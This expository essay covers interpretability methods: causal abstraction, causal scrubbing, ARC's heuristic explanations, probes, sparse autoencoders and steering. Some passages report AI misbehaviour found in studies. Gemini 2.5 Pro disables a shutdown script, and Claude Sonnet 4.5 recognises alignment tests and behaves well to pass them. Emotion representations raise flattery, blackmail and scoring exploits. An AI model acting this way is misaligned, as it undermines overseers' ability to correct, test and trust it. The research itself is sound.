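Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the real ones. The second standard is stricter, but matching activations is not quite the same as matching the network's steps. A set of transcoders could reproduce every layer's output and still compute each one differently, as Olah fears. The rule for the small four-input network of Geiger and colleagues predicts nothing about the second hidden layer, yet in a good sense the network follows it. Making that sense precise requires changing the network's activations as well as observing them.

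Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that some plausible explanations have turned out to be misleading, and that two teams have explained what appears to be the same model with mechanisms that contradict each other.

### Intervening and translating

The theory of causal abstraction compares a network with a simple algorithm. An *alignment map* says which internal states of the network correspond to which variables of the algorithm. Each permitted intervention on the network then has a counterpart in the algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if the following holds for all of these interventions:

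```
τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

L = the network          i    = an intervention on the network
H = the algorithm        ω(i) = its counterpart in the algorithm
τ = the alignment map
```

We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's variables, or we can translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the algorithm. If both routes always lead to the same result, the algorithm correctly answers every "what if" question about the network that its variables can express.

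The four-input network performs a task that psychologists have long used to study abstract thought. They show a subject two pairs of objects and test whether the subject can tell if the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at this, but pigeons have not. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first two objects match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree.

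In the network, the first two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, add up to p = |x1 − x2|, and the other two, h3 and h4, add up to q = |x3 − x4|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The first two of these add up to |p − q|, and the last layer combines all four:

```
output = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))
```

An output of 0 means "same relation", and a positive output means "different relation". The alignment map pairs the algorithm's first comparison with h1 and h2, where equal values mean "match". It pairs the second comparison with h3 and h4 in the same way.

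On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so p and q are both 1. The output is ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, which is correct. Now suppose we replace h1 and h2 with their values from a run in which the first pair is (1, 1). Both values are 0, so p falls to 0 while q stays at 1, and the output rises to 0.01, which means "different relation". The matching intervention on the algorithm changes only its first comparison, from "differ" to "match". The two comparisons then disagree, so the algorithm's output also changes to "different relation".

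As long as all inputs are 0 or 1, no such swap can make the network and the algorithm disagree. After any swap, p and q are still each 0 or 1, which leaves only four cases:

| p | q | Network's output | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | same relation |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | same relation |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | different relation |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | different relation |

Most networks do not fit an algorithm this neatly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. It is 100% here, but it would be about 69% if a researcher had paired the first comparison with h1 alone, because h2 carries the rest of the comparison. With 16 inputs to patch into and 16 to patch from, there are 256 possible swaps of h1, and only 176 give the answer the algorithm predicts. Ordinary accuracy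 would not show the mistake, since the network is right on all 16 inputs whichever neurons the researcher chooses.

The score also depends on which interventions researchers try and how they combine the results. An average of 99% could reflect a few scattered mismatches or complete failure on one rare kind of input. *Causal Abstraction* leaves these choices open and suggests that safety might require a perfect match on some inputs and a looser one on others.

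A description can get a perfect score on one range of inputs and still fail just outside it. Suppose the inputs can also be fractions, and take p = 1 and q = 0.001. Both pairs differ, so the right answer is "same relation". But the network's output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, which means "different relation". This does not contradict Geiger and colleagues, because they define the algorithm only for inputs of 0 and 1.

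The formula for the output shows that, for any input, the network outputs "different relation" exactly when one difference is more than 199 times the other. For inputs of 0 and 1, that can happen only when one difference is zero, so this rule gives the same answers as the three comparisons. One could say that the network follows the three comparisons and makes a mistake when a difference is tiny, or that it follows the 199 rule and makes no mistakes. Geiger and colleagues consider a similar case. Strictly, their theory favours the algorithm that fits exactly, but they allow that the other might explain more, for instance because it is simpler or because a larger system tends to correct the deviations as errors.

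Another network learned the task from examples instead of having its weights set by hand. No groups of neurons in it corresponded to the comparisons, but the algorithm did fit after a rotation of the hidden layer, which replaces individual neurons with directions that combine them. The rotation made the alignment map more flexible. Researchers disagree about how much flexibility to allow, because a flexible enough map can fit an algorithm to a network that does not follow it.

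### Causal scrubbing

Researchers often use interchange interventions to check one or two variables at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole explanation at once. The explanation must state which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what each part computes. The method then replaces activations with activations from other inputs, chosen at random from all those that should make no difference if the explanation is right. It tests whether performance stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention often tests whether the answer changes as predicted.

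Suppose a network takes three numbers, and someone claims that component A checks whether the first is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D computes whether either check succeeded. They also claim that component C and the third number don't matter. Under this description, A's activation in a run on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation from a run on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, but B's cannot, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any run. The program applies the same reasoning to whatever feeds into each component, so a single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs.

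Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. An earlier, informal analysis had suggested that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The scoring scale set performance with shuffled labels at 0% and the intact network's performance at 100%. The explanation scored 88% when it also specified how the first two heads get their information, and 84% when it specified this for the third head instead. Specifying both lowered the score to 72%. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways.

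The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer transformer with no MLPs. On the simple account, such a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This account recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction tends to help. Redwood Research raised the score to 86% by revising the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, to let it use more of the first layer's output, and to treat separately three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token.

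The improvement is hard to interpret because some of these changes made the explanation rule out less. An explanation in which every detail of the network matters would permit no replacements and score 100%, but it would explain nothing. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how much the explanation rules out.

A specific explanation can also score well and be wrong. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects. It can also give too high a score to an explanation that leaves out some components. For example, a network may rely on a shortcut and have other components that suppress the shortcut where it would give the wrong answer. On data where the shortcut works, those components only worsen the network's performance, so an explanation that ignores them may score higher than it should.

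Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which helped persuade his team to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards. He thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that was not a toy, and that researchers should instead judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. Another participant in the discussion replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing with reasonable success on many tiny models, and that earlier explanations of how networks do modular arithmetic had held up well. These judgements are compatible, and they leave open whether faithful explanations of large networks are hard to find or do not exist in a form people could understand.

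### Computation that no feature stands for

Causal scrubbing can show that an explanation is incomplete, but researchers still have to choose the terms for a better one, and many choose features. There is good evidence that networks represent some properties as directions in activation space. The *strong feature hypothesis* is the much broader claim that everything a network computes consists of operations on such features, and that each feature has a single meaning people can understand. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely, and safety researchers could search the catalogue for anything dangerous. Some interpretability researchers, including people who work on sparse autoencoders, warn against assuming the hypothesis is true.

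One argument is that representations can't explain everything a system does, because at some point it must act without consulting another representation that tells it what to do. A chess player may picture the board, but the picture doesn't explain how the player chooses a move on it. A network could move knights correctly because many small circuits jointly produce legal moves, without any feature for the rule for how knights move.

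The chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result. Some value in the program records the decision, but perhaps no single value records the reason, which is spread over the whole search. A language model may contain nothing like this search, but the example shows that a system can make good decisions for reasons that it does not represent in any one place.

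A feature may also have no meaning in terms of the input or output text. For example, many computer programs use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. If a network had such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it might find no pattern, although its role would be obvious to someone who understood the procedure it was part of.

The argument matters for safety because the property inspectors are looking for may not be a feature. Bacteria behave in many ways as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but nothing inside a bacterium represents that goal. If a model were deceptive in a similar way, an inspector could check every feature and find nothing wrong. Deception in language models may not take that form, but the possibility makes finding many features, even millions, weak evidence that there is nothing else to find.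 Causal scrubbing has an advantage over a catalogue of features here because its score will usually fall if an explanation treats something important as irrelevant.

### Explanations for a computer to read

If some of a network's computation has no meaning that people can grasp, one option is to still require explanations to match the mechanism, even if people can't understand them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes this approach. It wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can use to predict a network's behaviour.

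Mathematical proof would be the strictest test of whether a description matches the mechanism. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes work on compact proofs by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer on a simple task and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. A proof that checks every input gives the best bound but is very long, while a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes almost no work. Between these extremes, proofs that exploit more of the network's structure give better bounds for the same length. Compact proofs are therefore a demanding test of understanding, since a valid proof cannot rest on a false description of the network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare several interpretability methods and judge compact proofs promising.

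ARC does not expect proofs to work for large networks, because a proof must allow for every way in which the parts could interact. To prove that one curve detector in InceptionV1 activates a later one, for example, one must analyse the weights between them and also rule out any other neuron that cancels the effect. ARC therefore proposes *heuristic explanations*, in which one assumes that there is no such structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. Such conclusions may change if someone finds more structure.

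ARC compares heuristic explanations by how many bits of surprise they leave. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes 1 bit to state, since the gate could have been an AND gate, and leaves about 106 bits of surprise. A full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and "A or not A" is always true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

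People can understand that explanation, but ARC does not expect explanations to be understandable to people in general. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a hypothetical explanation of a single simple behaviour of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The explanation has as many parameters as the model. Nobody could read it, but a computer might be able to search for it while the model trains.

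Such explanations are meant to predict behaviour too rare to observe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds once in a million inputs and an explanation shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs, whereas about three million are enough to estimate the three separate chances.

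The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If the same rare trigger caused all three, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, and three million runs would probably include a few catastrophes. But if the conditions coincided in only one of every thousand cases where any of them held, those runs would probably include none, and the estimate would still be a billion times too low. A false explanation could therefore be much more dangerous here than no explanation, and nobody would notice the error by reading the explanation.

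ARC's safeguard is a general standard called the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. Because the explanation could just contain the answer, the algorithm must also do well on a range of related questions that could not be listed in the explanation in advance.

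The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, its conclusions must follow from structure it has identified. Suppose a simple argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Someone relying on samples would guess that the network always outputs 1. ARC's algorithm would use 1 for those hundred inputs only and keep its estimate for the rest at 0 until an explanation justified changing it.

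The principle remains a conjecture. In 2025, ARC reported an algorithm that competes with sampling on problems such as estimating how much of a space satisfies a set of random linear conditions. It also described progress on random MLPs and on trained two-layer MLPs. All of these are much simpler than a language model. Even if adequate explanations always exist, they are useful only if someone can find them. ARC has therefore also proposed a stronger version of the principle, under which finding an explanation takes about as much computation as training the network.

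## The case that a description should be judged by what it is used for

ARC wants explanations that predict behaviour too rare to observe, and for that purpose it does not matter whether anyone can read them. A researcher who wants to know why a chatbot gave one strange answer must be able to read the explanation, but may not need it to cover anything else. According to a third view of interpretability, which starts from such differences, we should judge a description of a network only by how well it serves its user's purpose.

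### More than one way to divide a network

Interpretability researchers often talk about finding a network's "true features" or carving it at its joints. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object that such talk assumes a "One True Decomposition", a single natural division of the network into parts. They recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that scientists often need several models of the same system for different aims. For example, one biologist describing a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to treat the lower-level one as more real. For the same reason, they reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist.

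Depending on the settings a researcher chooses, a sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrow ones in its place. For a pluralist, both results may be correct at different levels of detail, like a map of countries and a map of provinces. If there is only one correct list of features, at least one of the results must be wrong.

A feature can be useful for one purpose and a hindrance for another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the example of features for the language a text is written in. Researchers who want a model to answer in a chosen language strengthen this information, while those who build multilingual search remove it because it interferes with matching texts by meaning.

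Judging descriptions by their use does not make a false one true. A map of countries and a map of provinces can both be right because they agree wherever they overlap, but two accounts that give contradictory steps for the same computation cannot both be right. Williams and colleagues want to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and requiring causal understanding already rules out many of them. They also cite causal abstraction as a framework that suits pluralism, because it can relate one network to descriptions at several levels.

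### Proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view out of frustration with its own results. The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but in December 2025 Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts each project from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as catching a model that is scheming against its developers. Since the dangerous systems do not exist yet, the researchers choose a *proxy task*, a measurable task on present models on which progress would convince them they were getting closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

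In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The prompt warned that the model would shut down before it had finished, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they never had to look at an attention head or a feature.

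The team's work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 had gone less well. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what an error of a given size meant for any use of the autoencoder. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that only catches models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen test and still miss every strategic lie.

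A proxy task can be a test of understanding. In one study that Nanda praises, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Nanda's team thinks networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. The team thinks interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the heuristics.

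### The reply from those who want full understanding

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. Gao compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields little information, and the resulting picture may be wrong. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who open one often find that several of their assumptions were false. Seeing the whole state matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as they may when a model is scheming. Gao also argues that if a safety method works for reasons nobody understands, nobody will know when it is about to stop working.

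Pragmatists worry that researchers without a practical task cannot tell whether they are succeeding. Gao answers that good measures exist, but that every current method scores zero on the strictest ones, so researchers have to start with weaker measures and work up. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, and their explanation left out the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. Each of the earlier heads had 64 such channels. But the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, so its results do not show that ordinary models contain such small circuits. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to ordinary models.

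A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the ambitious programme's goal makes sense, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, a difficulty that led ARC to give up on proofs for large networks. If Gao would accept robust but uncertain answers, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one.

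Other critics think practical tasks distort research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods will survive only if they beat methods that don't use the model's internals, whether or not they produce understanding. A commenter on Nanda's essay asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the practical effects of their theories. Nanda concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it, but thinks too many people already do because they enjoy it. This part of the dispute is mostly about how to divide researchers' time. The harder question is whether an incomplete description is good enough for the cases that matter.

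In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) discuss scientists who train a network on data about a phenomenon, such as a disease, and then explain the network to learn about the disease. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation would not show that the disease works as the network does, because neither involves checking the disease's own mechanism. The explanation can still suggest how the disease might work. If outside evidence supports the suggestion, they count it as a hypothesis worth testing and as a weaker kind of understanding, which does not require every detail to be literally true.

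Their argument is about the world that a network models, but much the same holds for a description of the network itself. A description that only predicts the network's outputs can still be a useful hypothesis about its steps, which researchers can then test on its internals.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If we should judge descriptions by their use, we can ask how well they predict what a model will do in situations its developers did not test, which is one important use. Geiger and colleagues also think prediction and generalization are the best way to approach the question of whether a network implements an algorithm.

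In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer wrongly. They used five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of an algorithm. One asks whether a price lies between two bounds, and another asks the model to complete a sentence such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a drink to" with the right name. For each task, the researchers found directions in the residual stream that carry the algorithm's variables. They then altered the prompts in ways that should make no difference, such as adding typos or switching to another language, and chose alterations that made the model noticeably less accurate.

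Their most successful method is *counterfactual simulation*. In the task with names, the algorithm has a variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers take this variable's value from the run on an unfamiliar sentence and insert it into runs on several other sentences, which the model is known to complete correctly. If the model then picks the name in those sentences, first or second, that it should pick under the algorithm, it has probably computed the variable properly, and the researchers predict that its answer to the unfamiliar sentence is right.

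Huang and colleagues compared this with two methods that need no knowledge of the algorithm. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, here to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. These are the scores on the price task:

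| Method | Familiar prompts | Changed currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Linear probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

Anyone who tested only on familiar prompts would have chosen the probe, even though it does little better than guessing when the currency changes. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings. In the task with names, it scored 0.997 when the researchers changed the language, while the model's confidence scored 0.767.

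The method did less well where researchers knew less about the algorithm. On multiple-choice exam questions in a familiar format, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence. The questions ranged from international law to abstract algebra, so the algorithm could describe little more than how the model chooses among lettered options. The method also needs many runs for each prediction, and it predicts only whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the model will give.

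These results support the pragmatists' test, but they also support descriptions that match the mechanism. Directions with a higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted mistakes better, although this relationship did not hold when that accuracy was close to 100%. Some variables in early layers strongly affect the answer but predict mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes wrong later. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidates do equally well under intervention, researchers should prefer the one that predicts better. Researchers would then use usefulness to choose among faithful descriptions, but would still require faithfulness.

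### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Sparse autoencoders have done worse on tests of this kind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect users with harmful intentions from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. They expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to work well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

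They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and harmless requests containing harmful-looking text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect on the test prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. No single autoencoder feature fit the training data well. A combination of about twenty features did, but it performed distinctly worse than the probe on the test prompts, the opposite of what they had predicted. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

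Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, the probe's AUROC on unfamiliar prompts fell by about 0.05. But they could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to find a concept that the model uses, or whether the model has no simple concept of harmful intent. They also became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should perform better.

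The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They cleaned up the data before training any of the detectors, which probably improved the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also discover such flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on the alternative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares autoencoders with random baselines.

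Nanda's team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it and training a probe.

### Steering against simple baselines

*Steering* means changing a model's output by altering its activations as it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to steer two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts, taken from a public list of labelled autoencoder features, and also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text. For steering, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

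| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

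Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than any change to its activations. Even the difference in means, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, steered better than the autoencoder features.

Methods also ranked differently on detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best at detecting concepts but one of the worst at steering. Autoencoder features chosen using labelled examples were much better at detection and slightly worse at steering than those chosen without them. Counting words, which doesn't use the network's activations, detected the concepts almost as well as the best methods, so accurate detection of a concept is weak evidence about how a network represents it.

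Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels partly explained the autoencoders' low scores. The labels came from an automated process that tends to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by relabelling features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and seldom on others, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had done in AxBench, though they still did worse than prompting.

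The improvement suggests that many of the features Wu and colleagues tested could do more than their labels implied. The LoRA score comes from the old labels, and some of the improvement may have come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on the new labels. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the response, the gap between features and prompting had mostly closed. Easier concepts alone would not fully explain that. Prompting was still better in overall quality. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model and do not recommend it for products.

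Autoencoders still compare poorly with simple directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 test of controlling the language in which a Llama model answers. The difference in means scored 84.5 when computed from the activations and 42.3 when computed from autoencoder features. The two versions acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

### Why successful steering does not show that a description is true

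In Nanda's main example of useful interpretability, the description has to be true to serve its purpose. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

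This simple method worked in practice, but the meaning of the 8% depends on what the direction represents. If the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda does not think this happened, but notes that researchers must check for it. Measuring how strongly the direction changes behaviour cannot settle the question, because behaviour would change in either case.

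A direction can pass both detection and steering tests even if the network doesn't use it in its normal computation. Suppose a stream has three coordinates. The first and third are both 1 after "Ann" and −1 after "Bob", and the second is always 0. The final layer ignores the first coordinate and adds the third to twice the second, with a positive total favouring "she" and a negative one favouring "he".

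```
Ann:                    (1, 0, 1)      1 + 2 × 0    =  1    "she"
Bob:                    (−1, 0, −1)   −1 + 2 × 0    = −1    "he"
Ann, after the swap:    (0, −1, 1)     1 + 2 × (−1) = −1    "he"
```

A researcher proposes that the direction (1, 1, 0) represents gender. Its dot product with the stream is 1 for Ann and −1 for Bob, so it detects gender perfectly. The researcher subtracts (1, 1, 0) from Ann's stream to give it Bob's value along this direction, and the answer changes to "he". But on ordinary text the network gets the gender only from the third coordinate. The dot product differs between Ann and Bob only because of the first coordinate, which the network doesn't use. The subtraction changes the answer only because it also changes the second coordinate, which is constant on ordinary text.

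Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case of this kind that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. Careful experiments can expose the mistake. In the example, the swap gives the second coordinate a value it never takes on ordinary text. If the researcher holds that coordinate at 0 during the swap, the answer stays "she". Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend comparing an edit with others of the same size and checking for effects on unrelated behaviour. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because removing a feature that a network uses may change nothing if the network has another route to the same answer.

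Steering experiments on more complex concepts need the same care. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters with those emotions. They found representations that become active when an emotion is relevant to the current text or to what is likely to come next. These representations causally influence the model's preferences and how often it flatters users, blackmails people or cheats on tasks by exploiting flaws in their scoring.

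Sofroniew and colleagues describe the model as having "functional emotions". Anthropic, where they work, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. The company says the representations matter whether or not the model feels anything. The causal results make it unlikely that the representations are just by-products of emotional text. But even if strengthening a representation of fear makes blackmail more common, fear may not explain the blackmail a model attempts without steering. To show that it does, researchers would have to find the representation active at its ordinary strength before such attempts, and prevent some of them by blocking it.

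Someone who wants to monitor a model may not need to know whether a representation causes misbehaviour. If it reliably becomes active beforehand, it is a useful warning sign either way, provided that the connection also holds in situations the developers have not tested. The linear probe on the price task, for example, seemed reliable only until the currency changed.

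## Is an attention head a unit of computation?

Researchers must choose which parts of a network to describe, and in attention layers they usually choose heads. They often name a head after its attention pattern, but the pattern shows only how much weight the head gives each token. The head's output also depends on the vector its OV circuit produces from each token. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and its OV circuit produces a vector of length 0.1 from the first and a vector of length 5 from the second. After weighting, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the residual stream. The second, which looks nearly irrelevant in the attention pattern, contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

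### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers argued over attention patterns in a simpler kind of network, in which a recurrent component processes a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Many papers presented the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

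Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on how sensitive the output was to each word and the other on how much the output changed when they deleted it. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention scored about 0.37 against sensitivity and 0.3 against deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both scores were around 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent component with one that processes each word separately, agreement with sensitivity on the film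 reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent component caused the low agreement, because its vector for one word can contain information about all the others. A large weight on the vector for "waste" may therefore partly reflect other words.

For the other test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the network's weights were concentrated on "waste". The researchers found weights concentrated on other words, such as "was", that left the output at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. When the notes contained the few words that strongly indicate diabetes, moving attention away from those words did change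 the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the test of agreement convincing but rejected the test that replaced the attention weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained network would produce them. It is also unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same answer, because the average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number.

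Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Forcing the network to weight all words equally barely changed its accuracy on two news tasks, so they dropped those tasks. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points and found that the weights for patients without diabetes varied a great deal between networks. Then they trained whole networks to reproduce the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. These networks could be as accurate as the original with quite different weights, but for the same change in output, their weights could not diverge as far as the ones Jain and Wallace picked by hand.

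They tested whether the adversaries' weights were equally informative by giving each set of weights to a simple network that processes every word in isolation. The table shows the network's score with each set, where 1 is perfect.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
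| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they contain information about which words matter that a different network can use. The adversary's weights did as well as the original's on anaemia but much worse on the other tasks. On both sets of film reviews they were worse than equal weighting, even though the adversary for long reviews was as accurate as the original. The comparison is not quite fair for diabetes, because that adversary had diverged so far that its own score was only 0.690.

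*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also objected that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary had to repeat the original network's mistakes, which biased it towards similar attention. It added that unless we know which explanations are plausible for a text, we cannot tell whether very different attention is a trick or a second legitimate explanation.

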